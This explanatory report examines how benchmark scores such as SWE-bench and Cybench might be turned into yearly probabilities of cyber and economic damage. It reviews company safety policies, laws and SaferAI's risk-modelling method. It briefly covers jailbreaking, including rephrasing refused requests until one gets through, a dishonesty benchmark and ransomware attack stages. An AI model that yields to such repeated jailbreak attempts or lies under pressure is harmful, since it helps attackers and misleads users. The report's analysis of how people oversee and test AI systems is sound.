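# Using benchmark scores such as SWE-bench to estimate economic and cyber harm from AI

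## What benchmark scores, thresholds and risk tolerances are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench Verified tests how well a model repairs software, and Cybench tests how well it hacks. Developers also use scores as thresholds, promising to test a new model further or guard it better if it scores high enough. Some risk researchers would like to convert a score into the damage, in dollars per year, that a model is likely to cause. Most of their work concerns cyberattacks, because the damage is financial and there are some records of how much already occurs.

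*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-sentence example of a rule that links a benchmark score to a risk tolerance. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, its developer has to maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the model, to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The paper prints "damages below $500M", evidently a slip for "above".) The paper, whose authors are nearly all at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, calls the example fictional and adds in a footnote that such links are still hard to establish. The 60% is therefore not a finding, but the example is useful because it has the main parts that a real rule would need.

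### The parts of the rule

The Cybench score is the *key risk indicator* (KRI), a measurable proxy for risk. The security level is the *key control indicator* (KCI), a measurable signal of how well the safeguards work. The 1% chance of $500 million is the *risk tolerance*, the most harm that a developer or regulator will accept, stated as a probability and a severity per year. Campos and colleagues prefer that regulators set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. If the severity can't be quantified, Campos and colleagues accept a described scenario with a probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

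They claim that any two of these parts fix the third. Write *s* for the score, *c* for the strength of the controls and *L* for the damage in a year. A risk model, meaning a step-by-step account of how the AI's abilities could lead to damage, gives the probability of a bad year for each pair of *s* and *c*. The rule is then:

$$P(L > 500\ \text{million dollars} \mid s, c) < 0.01$$

A developer that has chosen a risk tolerance can use a model's score to work out the weakest acceptable controls. It can also start from the tolerance and a fixed set of controls and work out the highest acceptable score. Campos and colleagues think developers usually do the latter in practice, because they have few safeguards to choose from and can mostly vary only how capable the model is. A developer that cannot reach the necessary controls has to pause development until it can.

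This only works while everything else stays the same. The same score and controls would lead to more damage if twice as many criminals used AI, and to less if companies patched their systems faster. Campos and colleagues ask developers to watch for outside changes, such as growing criminal use of language models or better tools built around them, but someone then has to keep re-estimating the 60% as those changes happen.

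The control in the example is also incomplete. Security level 3 makes the model harder to steal, but a criminal with an ordinary paid account doesn't need to steal it. The relevant control against that criminal is a limit on how often users can "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into answering requests it should refuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable control of this kind. A usable rule would probably need both a security level and a jailbreak limit.

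A risk tolerance can limit the chance that damage exceeds some amount (an *exceedance probability*) without limiting the *expected annual loss*, which is the average over all the ways the year could go. For example, a tolerance might allow at most a 1% chance per year of losing more than $500 million. A 0.9% chance of losing $50 billion would satisfy it, even though that adds $450 million to the expected annual loss. So would a certain loss of $400 million every year. Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as the product of probability and severity, which here would be $5 million a year, but a 10% chance of losing $50 million has the same product and few people would call it the same risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths, which amounts to drawing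 a curve instead of a single point.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares $500 million with the thresholds in a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. The department counted a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if direct losses exceeded $100 million, and a cyberattack on data if losses reached $1 billion.

### What the two tests measure

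SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects written in Python. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that the project's developers later resolved by changing the code. The model is given the report or request, along with the code from before that change, and must write its own change. A grading program then runs the project's tests, which the model isn't shown. A problem counts as solved only if the tests that failed until the developers' change now pass, and the tests that passed both before and after it still pass. The score is the percentage of problems solved, with no partial credit. Human reviewers screened the problems to remove unclear reports and unfair tests, but defects remain.

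Cybench consists of 40 exercises from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of hackers race to break deliberately vulnerable programs, websites and encryption schemes. Each exercise hides a secret string, the flag, and finding it proves the attack worked. The model runs commands, reads the output and tries again until it submits the right flag or runs out of attempts. The score is the percentage of flags found. *Cybench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also reports runs with subtasks, which are intermediate questions that lead to the flag. Subtask results show how far a model gets on exercises it cannot finish.

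The exercises vary widely in difficulty. The benchmark ranks them by *first solve time*, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. First solve time is a better measure than a label such as "hard" because it comes from people who were trying to win, but it depends on which teams competed and which exercises they tried first. It also doesn't predict how long a model will take. In the original tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, finished subtask runs on all 40 exercises in about 171 minutes, including runs with wrong answers.

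The score does not depend on first solve time. Each of the 40 exercises counts for 2.5 percentage points, so a model scores 60% by solving any 24 of them. A model that solves the 24 quickest exercises gets the same score as one that fails some easy ones but solves several that took people most of a day, and the second model is surely more worrying. A developer who wanted a more informative indicator could add the longest first solve time at which the model reliably succeeds.

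### From a coding score to a cyberattack

Neither benchmark measures damage, and SWE-bench does not involve an attack, but a coding score may still bear on cyber harm. Malware is software, so a model that writes better programs can probably write better malware. Finding a security flaw also takes much the same skill as repairing a bug, since both require reading a large, unfamiliar body of code and working out where its behaviour departs from what its programmers intended. Campos and colleagues, who treat the risk tolerance as a budget, also suggest that a developer that focuses on coding ability might have to set aside more of it for cyber misuse.

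But solving SWE-bench tasks differs greatly from carrying out a cyberattack. SWE-bench provides a description of the fault, whereas an attacker often has to find one that nobody has reported. The attacker then has to get into a network, avoid detection and turn the access into money, none of which SWE-bench tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of an AI system whose malicious code most basic security products would detect and stop. Such a system would probably do no damage in a monitored network, however well it programs. Better coding also helps defenders, who can use the same models to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. So a model with a higher SWE-bench score could add a lot to the damage from cybercrime, add very little, or even reduce it.

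People often confuse a hazard with a risk. A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a model that can write working attack code. Harm is the damage, and likelihood is the chance that it happens within some period. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. A benchmark score is evidence about the hazard. The likelihood of harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well prepared everyone else is. Koessler and colleagues looked at company policies in 2024 and found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. They point out that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or defences may improve.

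Criminals did plenty of damage before language models existed, so a model is responsible only for the increase over that baseline, which is called its *uplift*. Koessler and colleagues want developers to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They admit that the baseline is unclear. It could be a world with no AI, or today's world with the AI systems already on the market. If developers use the second baseline, they can excuse reckless behavior because their competitors are reckless too.

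It is easier to draw conclusions from a low benchmark score than from a high one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for a company safety policy in which a model counts as below the level of concern only if it scores below a set cutoff on every listed benchmark. This is reasonable if the testers got the best out of the model, because a model that fails the exercises will probably fail at the real task, whereas one that passes them may still fail at it.

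### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer promises further tests or safeguards. One example is a score of 60% on Cybench, though most companies describe their thresholds in words. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, and means much the same as a risk tolerance. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

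Their main argument for risk thresholds is that society cares about harm, and a capability threshold can be set on a capability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also measure different dangers in the same units. Without them, a company might accept ten times as much risk from hacking as from biological weapons without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

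The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement, which are both weak on rare, very large events. Koessler and colleagues also worry about incentives. If a product's release depends on a risk estimate, the company has a reason to produce a low one, and the uncertainty makes that easy to do. Someone also has to decide how much harm is worth accepting for the benefits of AI, and people will disagree about that even if they agree on every estimate.

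They therefore recommend that a company first set a risk threshold. The company then builds risk models of the main routes from a capability to harm, and uses them to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed that threshold unless it adds safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its day-to-day decisions mainly by testing against it. The risk estimate is only one of the inputs to the capability threshold.

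*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* also prefers to rely mainly on capability thresholds. It says a good threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to the danger in question, and that experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. A SWE-bench threshold, such as a score of 70%, would be convenient to measure and easy to agree on, but it would be unlikely to correspond strongly to the danger.

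SaferAI is more critical of capability thresholds. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, it argues that a company that sets one has already chosen a risk tolerance, knowingly or not. The essay describes a typical disagreement in which one person thinks a model is too dangerous even with the planned safeguards, because it could contribute to more than a million deaths, while another puts the chance of that at about 5% and finds this acceptable. Further testing of the model would not settle their dispute. More recently, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposed basing all misuse thresholds on expected harm, with benchmark scores used as inputs to risk models for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

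SaferAI is right that a company has a risk tolerance whether or not it writes it down, and writing it down at least lets outsiders argue with it. But that doesn't improve the estimate the company compares it with. Until the estimates get better, Koessler and colleagues' arrangement looks safer.

### Is there a damage figure for SWE-bench?

No known published work derives a yearly probability of damage from a SWE-bench score. Campos and colleagues used Cybench for the worked example in the text of their first version, in February 2025, and kept the same figures when they revised it. SaferAI's method for rating companies, which Stelling and colleagues set out, gives credit for measurable risk indicators, such as benchmarks, but its criteria do not single out SWE-bench. None of the twelve company safety policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed expresses risk tolerance as severity times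 probability.

A calculation of a similar shape does exist for copyright. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates the yearly legal liability of a company whose model reproduces protected text:

$$\text{yearly liability} = N \times j \times k \times f \times e \times A$$

Here *N* is the number of queries per year, *j* the share of them that are jailbreak attempts, *k* the share of those attempts that concern copyrighted material, *f* the share of those in which the model fails by complying, *e* the chance that such a failure leads to legal action or a payment, and *A* the average loss when it does. The benchmark supplies only the failure rate, *f*, so the other values have to come from other sources. The paper puts the chance of enforcement, *e*, at roughly one in a thousand. If the true figure is one in a hundred, the liability is ten times larger with the same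 benchmark score. The paper acknowledges this uncertainty and aims only for the right order of magnitude.

A version for SWE-bench would need the number of attackers, how often each tries, how much a better coding model raises their chance of success, and what each success costs the victim. SWE-bench could help estimate only the attackers' chance of success, and only indirectly.

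## What AI companies' safety policies say about benchmark scores and damage

AI companies have used SWE-bench in their safety work mainly to watch for models that could speed up AI research. No known company policy uses a SWE-bench score to limit cybercrime or economic damage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies on severe AI risks that companies had published by December 2025. METR names xAI and Magic as relying much more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks.

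Companies use benchmark scores to rule out a danger, decide when to test a model more closely, and decide when to add safeguards. Each use requires a score to show something different about harm.

### Ruling a danger out

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, the template mentioned earlier, is for developers whose models are well behind the best. A developer that adopts it can skip expensive tests for dangerous abilities if its model scores below a cutoff on general benchmarks, such as exam questions and programming exercises, and below another on benchmarks closer to the danger. For hacking, the latter could be Cybench or eyeballvul, a test of finding flaws in source code. The developer also must not have trained the model specially on biological data. METR leaves the cutoffs blank, but recommends setting them well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from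 early 2024. If a model fails any condition, the developer has to start the expensive tests and, depending on the results, may have to add safeguards or stop development.

This use of a score assumes only that any model able to do the harm would score above the cutoff. It doesn't require an estimate of how much damage a high-scoring model would cause. The assumption can be wrong, because some harm doesn't require the tested skill. For example, a model that fails most of Cybench might write very good phishing emails.

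Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified in a similar way until early 2026. It used only the tasks that would take a software engineer more than an hour by the benchmark's estimates, 42 at first and later 45. The cutoff was an average pass rate above 50% over 10 runs. Anthropic considered a model below the cutoff not yet able to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, an ability it called a "checkpoint" on the way to automating AI research. The scores below come from Anthropic's system cards, or test reports, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for Opus 4.5, and for Sonnet 4.6.

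| Model | Released | Average number solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48% |

Sonnet 4.6 missed the cutoff by less than one task, which is too close to mean much. If the 45 tasks are a sample of the work they represent, the choice of tasks alone could give the pass rate a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or three tasks. Running each task ten times doesn't reduce that error. The test was also easier than the work it was meant to represent, because it was meant to cover tasks of two to eight hours but accepted tasks of a little over an hour. This errs on the side of caution when the aim is to rule out a danger, because a model that fails the shorter tasks will presumably fail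 the longer ones.

The checkpoint originally had a second test, in which the model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic's cutoff was success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both passed. Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. This was consistent with the test's purpose, since passing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. But each time a company retires such a test, it needs another reason to believe the model is safe.

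By February 2026, it made little difference whether a model crossed the 50% line, because Anthropic had already done everything the checkpoint required, according to its card for Opus 4.6. It had adopted its ASL-3 security standard, which protects against theft of the model, and had begun testing for the full AI research threshold. It also expected to discontinue most of its automated tests in this area because Opus 4.6 had saturated them. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy on 24 February 2026 and seems to have dropped the checkpoint then. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, does not include it. On the published scores, no Claude model had crossed the 50% line before Anthropic dropped the checkpoint.

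### Deciding when to look more closely

Magic, a startup that builds coding models, adopted a safety policy in 2024 that used a benchmark score as a trigger. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, Magic would have to add a full set of tests for dangerous abilities, with planned safeguards, before developing the model much further or releasing it. METR's template lists a score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, so Magic was in effect promising to start full testing once it had caught up with the leading companies.

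A benchmark score used to trigger further tests only has to rise roughly as the danger rises. A false alarm takes some staff time and delays a release, so a coding benchmark can serve as a trigger without showing anything about the amount of damage. A missed alarm is worse. If scores stayed below 50%, Magic would not have to run the dangerous-capability tests, so its trigger also served to rule out danger and had to be reliable enough for that.

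Anthropic's checkpoint had a similar role. The company's first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with the checkpoint, which called only for more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that such abilities, at the level it originally considered, did not justify ASL-3 protections. This is an example of the problem Koessler and colleagues describe, in which a company sets a capability threshold and later decides that the capability is less harmful than it thought.

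OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, partly to measure "model autonomy", one of the risks it then tracked under its safety policy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that policy, splits model autonomy into several parts and moves the part closest to SWE-bench into a category called AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in that category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI has reported SWE-bench scores as evidence about this category, but the definition of High doesn't include any benchmark score.

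OpenAI uses numerical triggers internally. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, describes automated tests that the company runs before releasing a model. OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier of risk. A high score leads to further work, such as attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model and tests by outside organisations. OpenAI then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". The framework doesn't give the threshold scores, so outsiders can't check whether a result should have led to further work.

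Scores also affect how OpenAI plans. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as if every new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity, but it didn't claim that a 76% score corresponded to a particular amount of crime.

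### Deciding when to add safeguards

Justifying safeguards with a benchmark score alone is much harder. The company has to believe that models scoring above the threshold would cause unacceptable harm without the safeguards, and that the safeguards would reduce that harm enough. The fictional rule about 60% on Cybench ties safeguards to a score alone, so it would need a risk model to support it.

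xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has published numerical limits, but they mostly measure the model's behaviour. Its 2025 risk management framework sets two conditions for release. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. The limit on restricted queries is a key control indicator, since it measures how well the safeguards work, and xAI would apply it whatever the model could do.

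Estimating harm from the first limit requires assuming that criminals ask roughly the questions in the test and give up when the model refuses, but they can rephrase a request and try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. The harm also depends on how useful the answer is, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. The MASK limit is even harder to connect to damage. A model that lies in 49% of the test cases would pass and one that lies in 51% would fail, but xAI has published no estimate of how much safer the first model is. According to METR's comparison, xAI also describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", so it hasn't committed to using them.

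OpenAI, by contrast, has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This lets it apply safeguards once it can no longer prove a model is safe, without having to prove that a high score means danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out its Critical cyber level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI has since rated the model Critical, based on results covered in "How well cyber tests predict success in realistic attacks".

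OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI tightened security, began to monitor Astra for risky actions in all its agentic uses, and paused only the internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. This partial pause would be consistent with the framework if OpenAI had already specified those safeguards, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether it had.

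### How much damage the policies and laws have in mind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which by its definition means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion is 400 times the $500 million in the Cybench example. OpenAI says it also guards against smaller harms, but the framework's thresholds are meant for the largest ones.

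Its two cyber levels describe what a model can do:

- **High:** The model removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from operating on a larger scale. It might carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model.
- **Critical:** The model can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards even while the model is still in development.

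Neither level includes a sum of money or a probability. OpenAI reasons that High capabilities could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by multiplying existing kinds of attack, and that Critical capabilities could let a single actor cause a catastrophe. Both are plausible, but ordinary attacks would have to increase enormously to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in extra damage. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a steady rise in ordinary crime doesn't obviously meet that condition.

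California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses a lower figure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk and how they assess models against those thresholds, but they don't have to state how likely the harm is.

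The SB 53 threshold applies to a "single incident", so it can exclude large total losses from cybercrime. Suppose that AI caused 2,000 extra ransomware attacks in a year, costing $1 million each. The total would be $2 billion, four times the limit in the Cybench example, but each attack would fall far below the SB 53 threshold. A company could therefore comply with the law without ever estimating this kind of damage. The requirement that the model act without oversight also excludes most cases in which a criminal uses AI as a tool.

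Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each large-scale risk, with at least one tier that the current model hasn't reached. Including estimates of risk in the tiers is optional. Signatories must separately estimate the probability and severity of harm. They could give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but a purely verbal rating such as "moderate" would also meet the requirement.

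No developer is known to have published a yearly probability of economic damage from its models. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, but it doesn't include the estimates. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic uses quantitative risk modelling to help justify a conclusion about biological weapons, also without giving figures. Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk, but its policy doesn't require a numerical answer. The policy's four capability thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

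Google DeepMind's wording is perhaps the closest to a risk threshold. As METR quotes it, a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction when its help to attackers results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Additional expected harm is the right quantity to use, but the definition includes no limit on how much is acceptable.

### What auditors found

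Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each policy and criterion, they gave a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

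The results on risk tolerance are the most relevant to damage estimates. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition that an outsider could measure. Combining the best practices would have earned only 39% on analysis and evaluation of risk, the part of the audit that covers tolerances and indicators. That was the lowest such score for any part of the audit, compared with 75% for governance. Companies can copy governance from other industries, but nobody has a well-tested method for estimating the risk from a new AI model.

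SaferAI, the organisation behind the audit, also developed the approach its criteria follow, which calls for explicit tolerances, indicators and safeguards that fit together. A company that thinks numerical tolerances would be spurious will therefore score badly however careful it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not do what their written commitments say. The audit also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The finding on tolerances still holds, and anyone can check it by looking for a number in the policies.

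The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their written policies. For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded companies using 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company did better than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The index is useful for comparing companies, but its grades can't be converted into probabilities of damage.

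### Why companies prefer judgement

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance because a fixed test may miss a danger that nobody had thought of, or may be far stricter than the danger warrants. Its best tests also changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. Anthropic instead required itself to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic still says that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds because they give it flexibility while risk assessment methods are still developing.

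OpenAI adds that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways of getting results from it. That would make a fixed cutoff out of date even if the model never changed. These are good reasons not to treat a score as conclusive, and Anthropic's experience supports them. Its models saturated most of its AI research tests within about a year without, in the company's view, reaching the ability the tests were meant to warn of.

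But the judgement that replaced the tests has been fragile too. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. For Opus 4.6, it surveyed 16 employees and reported that none believed the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. At first, however, three of the 16 had thought this likely and two had thought the model could already do it. Anthropic followed up with these five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier standard or were more doubtful on reflection. That may well be right, but it is uncomfortable that the decision depended on a company's follow-up conversations with its own staff about a product it was about to release. Anthropic itself called the case more tenuous than for any earlier model and, as a precaution,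 published a report on sabotage risks that its policy required only at the higher level.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a company whose model passes every test for an ability should either presume that the model has it or admit that its tests were inadequate. This is a little too strict for tests meant only to rule an ability out, because passing them leaves open whether the model has it. But he is right that the company should respond in some way when a model passes them all, and a company that chooses its response only after seeing the scores can always find a reason to carry on.

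Benchmarks still play a part in these judgements. Anthropic now considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. It has measured that speed with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that progress on the index had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the starting point chosen for the change. Most of that range is at or above a doubling. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. This conclusion depended more on the explanation for the speed-up than on its size, and outsiders are poorly placed to check that explanation. For Claude Opus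 4.8, Anthropic relied on a comparison with its most capable existing model and concluded that the new model did not go beyond it (*System Card*, 2026).

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, defends the looser policy on the ground that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. Stelling and colleagues, however, found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification, and that phrases such as "may consider" gave companies discretion over the most important decisions. SB 53 may encourage vague wording, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A precise number is easier for the state to enforce than a promise of an "appropriate" response, so committing to one is much riskier for the company.

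METR's template suggests that a developer publish two scores for each danger. The lower score would be an early warning, and the developer would be confident that a model scoring below it lacks the dangerous ability. The higher score would be the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. If a model scored between the two, the developer would have to rely on judgement, but outsiders would know when it had started to do so and would notice if it changed either number after seeing the results.

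## How a risk model turns a score into an annual probability of damage

SaferAI has published a method for the kind of risk estimate that a cutoff such as 60% on Cybench would need. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, meaning particular kinds of attack by particular kinds of attacker.
2. Split each scenario into *risk factors*, quantities that people can estimate separately.
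3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. This is the *baseline risk*.
4. Pick the benchmarks that will serve as key risk indicators.
5. Estimate the uplift in each factor as the benchmark score rises.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Experts use the score when they estimate uplift, a step that relies almost entirely on judgement.

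### Scenarios and risk factors

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI grades attackers from hobbyists to the strongest state hacking units, using a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. Its lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 possible combinations. For the cyber study, SaferAI favoured combinations that were common in past attacks and dropped those that were unrealistic or that AI seemed unlikely to affect. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from an amateur who alters the bank details on a company's invoice to a state agency that steals missile designs.

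Narrow scenarios are easier to estimate but leave out more crime, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their nine scenarios don't add up to total cyber risk. A tolerance of 1% a year applies to the total. A developer would therefore have to decide how much of the total each scenario represents, and give it a matching share of the 1%.

The damage in each scenario depends on four risk factors:

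$$\text{expected annual loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{probability of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

AI could change each factor for a different reason. Easier tools might draw in new criminals, and automation might let each criminal attack more often. Better code might get past more defences, and searching stolen files quickly might let attackers demand larger ransoms.

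The probability of success is the most complicated factor, because an attack has many stages. SaferAI takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, spreading to other machines and taking data out. A tactic becomes a stage in the risk model only if failure there would end the attack. The probability of success is then a product of conditional probabilities:

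$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \cdots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1})$$

Here *s*₁ means success at the first stage, and each later term is the chance of passing a stage for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. This condition matters because a company that failed to keep an attacker out probably has weak defences inside as well. If an attacker can try two independent routes through the same stage, with chances *a* and *b* of success, the probability that at least one works is *a* + *b* − *ab*. For example, routes with chances of 40% and 30% give a combined chance of 58%.

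Because the model multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage, small changes in the same direction compound. If AI raises the chance of passing each of ten stages by a tenth, the whole attack succeeds 2.6 times as often. Experts who overestimate each stage's probability by a tenth will also overstate the final probability by a factor of 2.6.

Splitting the attack into even smaller stages makes each question simpler and easier to match to a benchmark. However, Murray and colleagues point out that experts who answer very narrow questions may each imagine a different route through the attack. The product of their answers may then not correspond to any attack that someone would carry out.

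### How firm the baseline is

The cyber study documents one baseline in full, for criminal groups of about ten people that break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

SaferAI estimated the number of groups starting from about 700 *affiliates*, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. It assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attacked firms this small, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups that remained got in through a flaw in public-facing software. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

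SaferAI estimated attempts per group in three ways. A calculation from staff time gave 150 a year, one from known successful attacks gave 350, and one from how often a group must succeed to stay motivated gave 400. SaferAI settled on 200. The risk model then has ten stages at which an attack can fail, with chances of success from 90% for collecting the victim's data down to 30% for getting paid. Multiplying the most likely value for every stage gives 1.9%, so 2,000 attempts would bring in about 38 ransoms a year. (The published risk model draws each value from a range instead, so its own average will differ.)

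This part of the calculation has the most data behind it, yet the number of groups is still uncertain by a factor of 40. The factors also depend on each other. The figure of 350 attempts assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, whether or not anyone pays, but the most likely values for the technical stages multiply to only about 6%. At 6%, the same records of successful attacks would imply well over 500 attempts.

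One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test such reviews, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some numbers might be false. Murray and colleagues report that the reviewer objected to all three, but called one that SaferAI had raised from 50% to 85% only "a little high" and suggested 60%. A review like this would probably catch a gross error, but it can't show that the original 50% was right.

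### Why SaferAI kept only two benchmarks

SaferAI prefers benchmarks to other evidence about uplift mainly because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them on a new model. Experiments that compare attackers with and without AI help would measure uplift more directly, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date. Reports of real incidents involving AI were too scarce to use instead.

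Murray and colleagues looked at 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Most of the other benchmarks were not realistic enough or had scoring problems. Many use multiple-choice questions, which are very different from carrying out an attack, and some use a language model to grade the answers, so changing the grader would change the scores. SaferAI also wanted benchmarks that other researchers trusted and that the best models had not yet saturated.

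Finally, SaferAI had to be able to rank the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, it could use the time the first human team took to solve each task. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check a sample.

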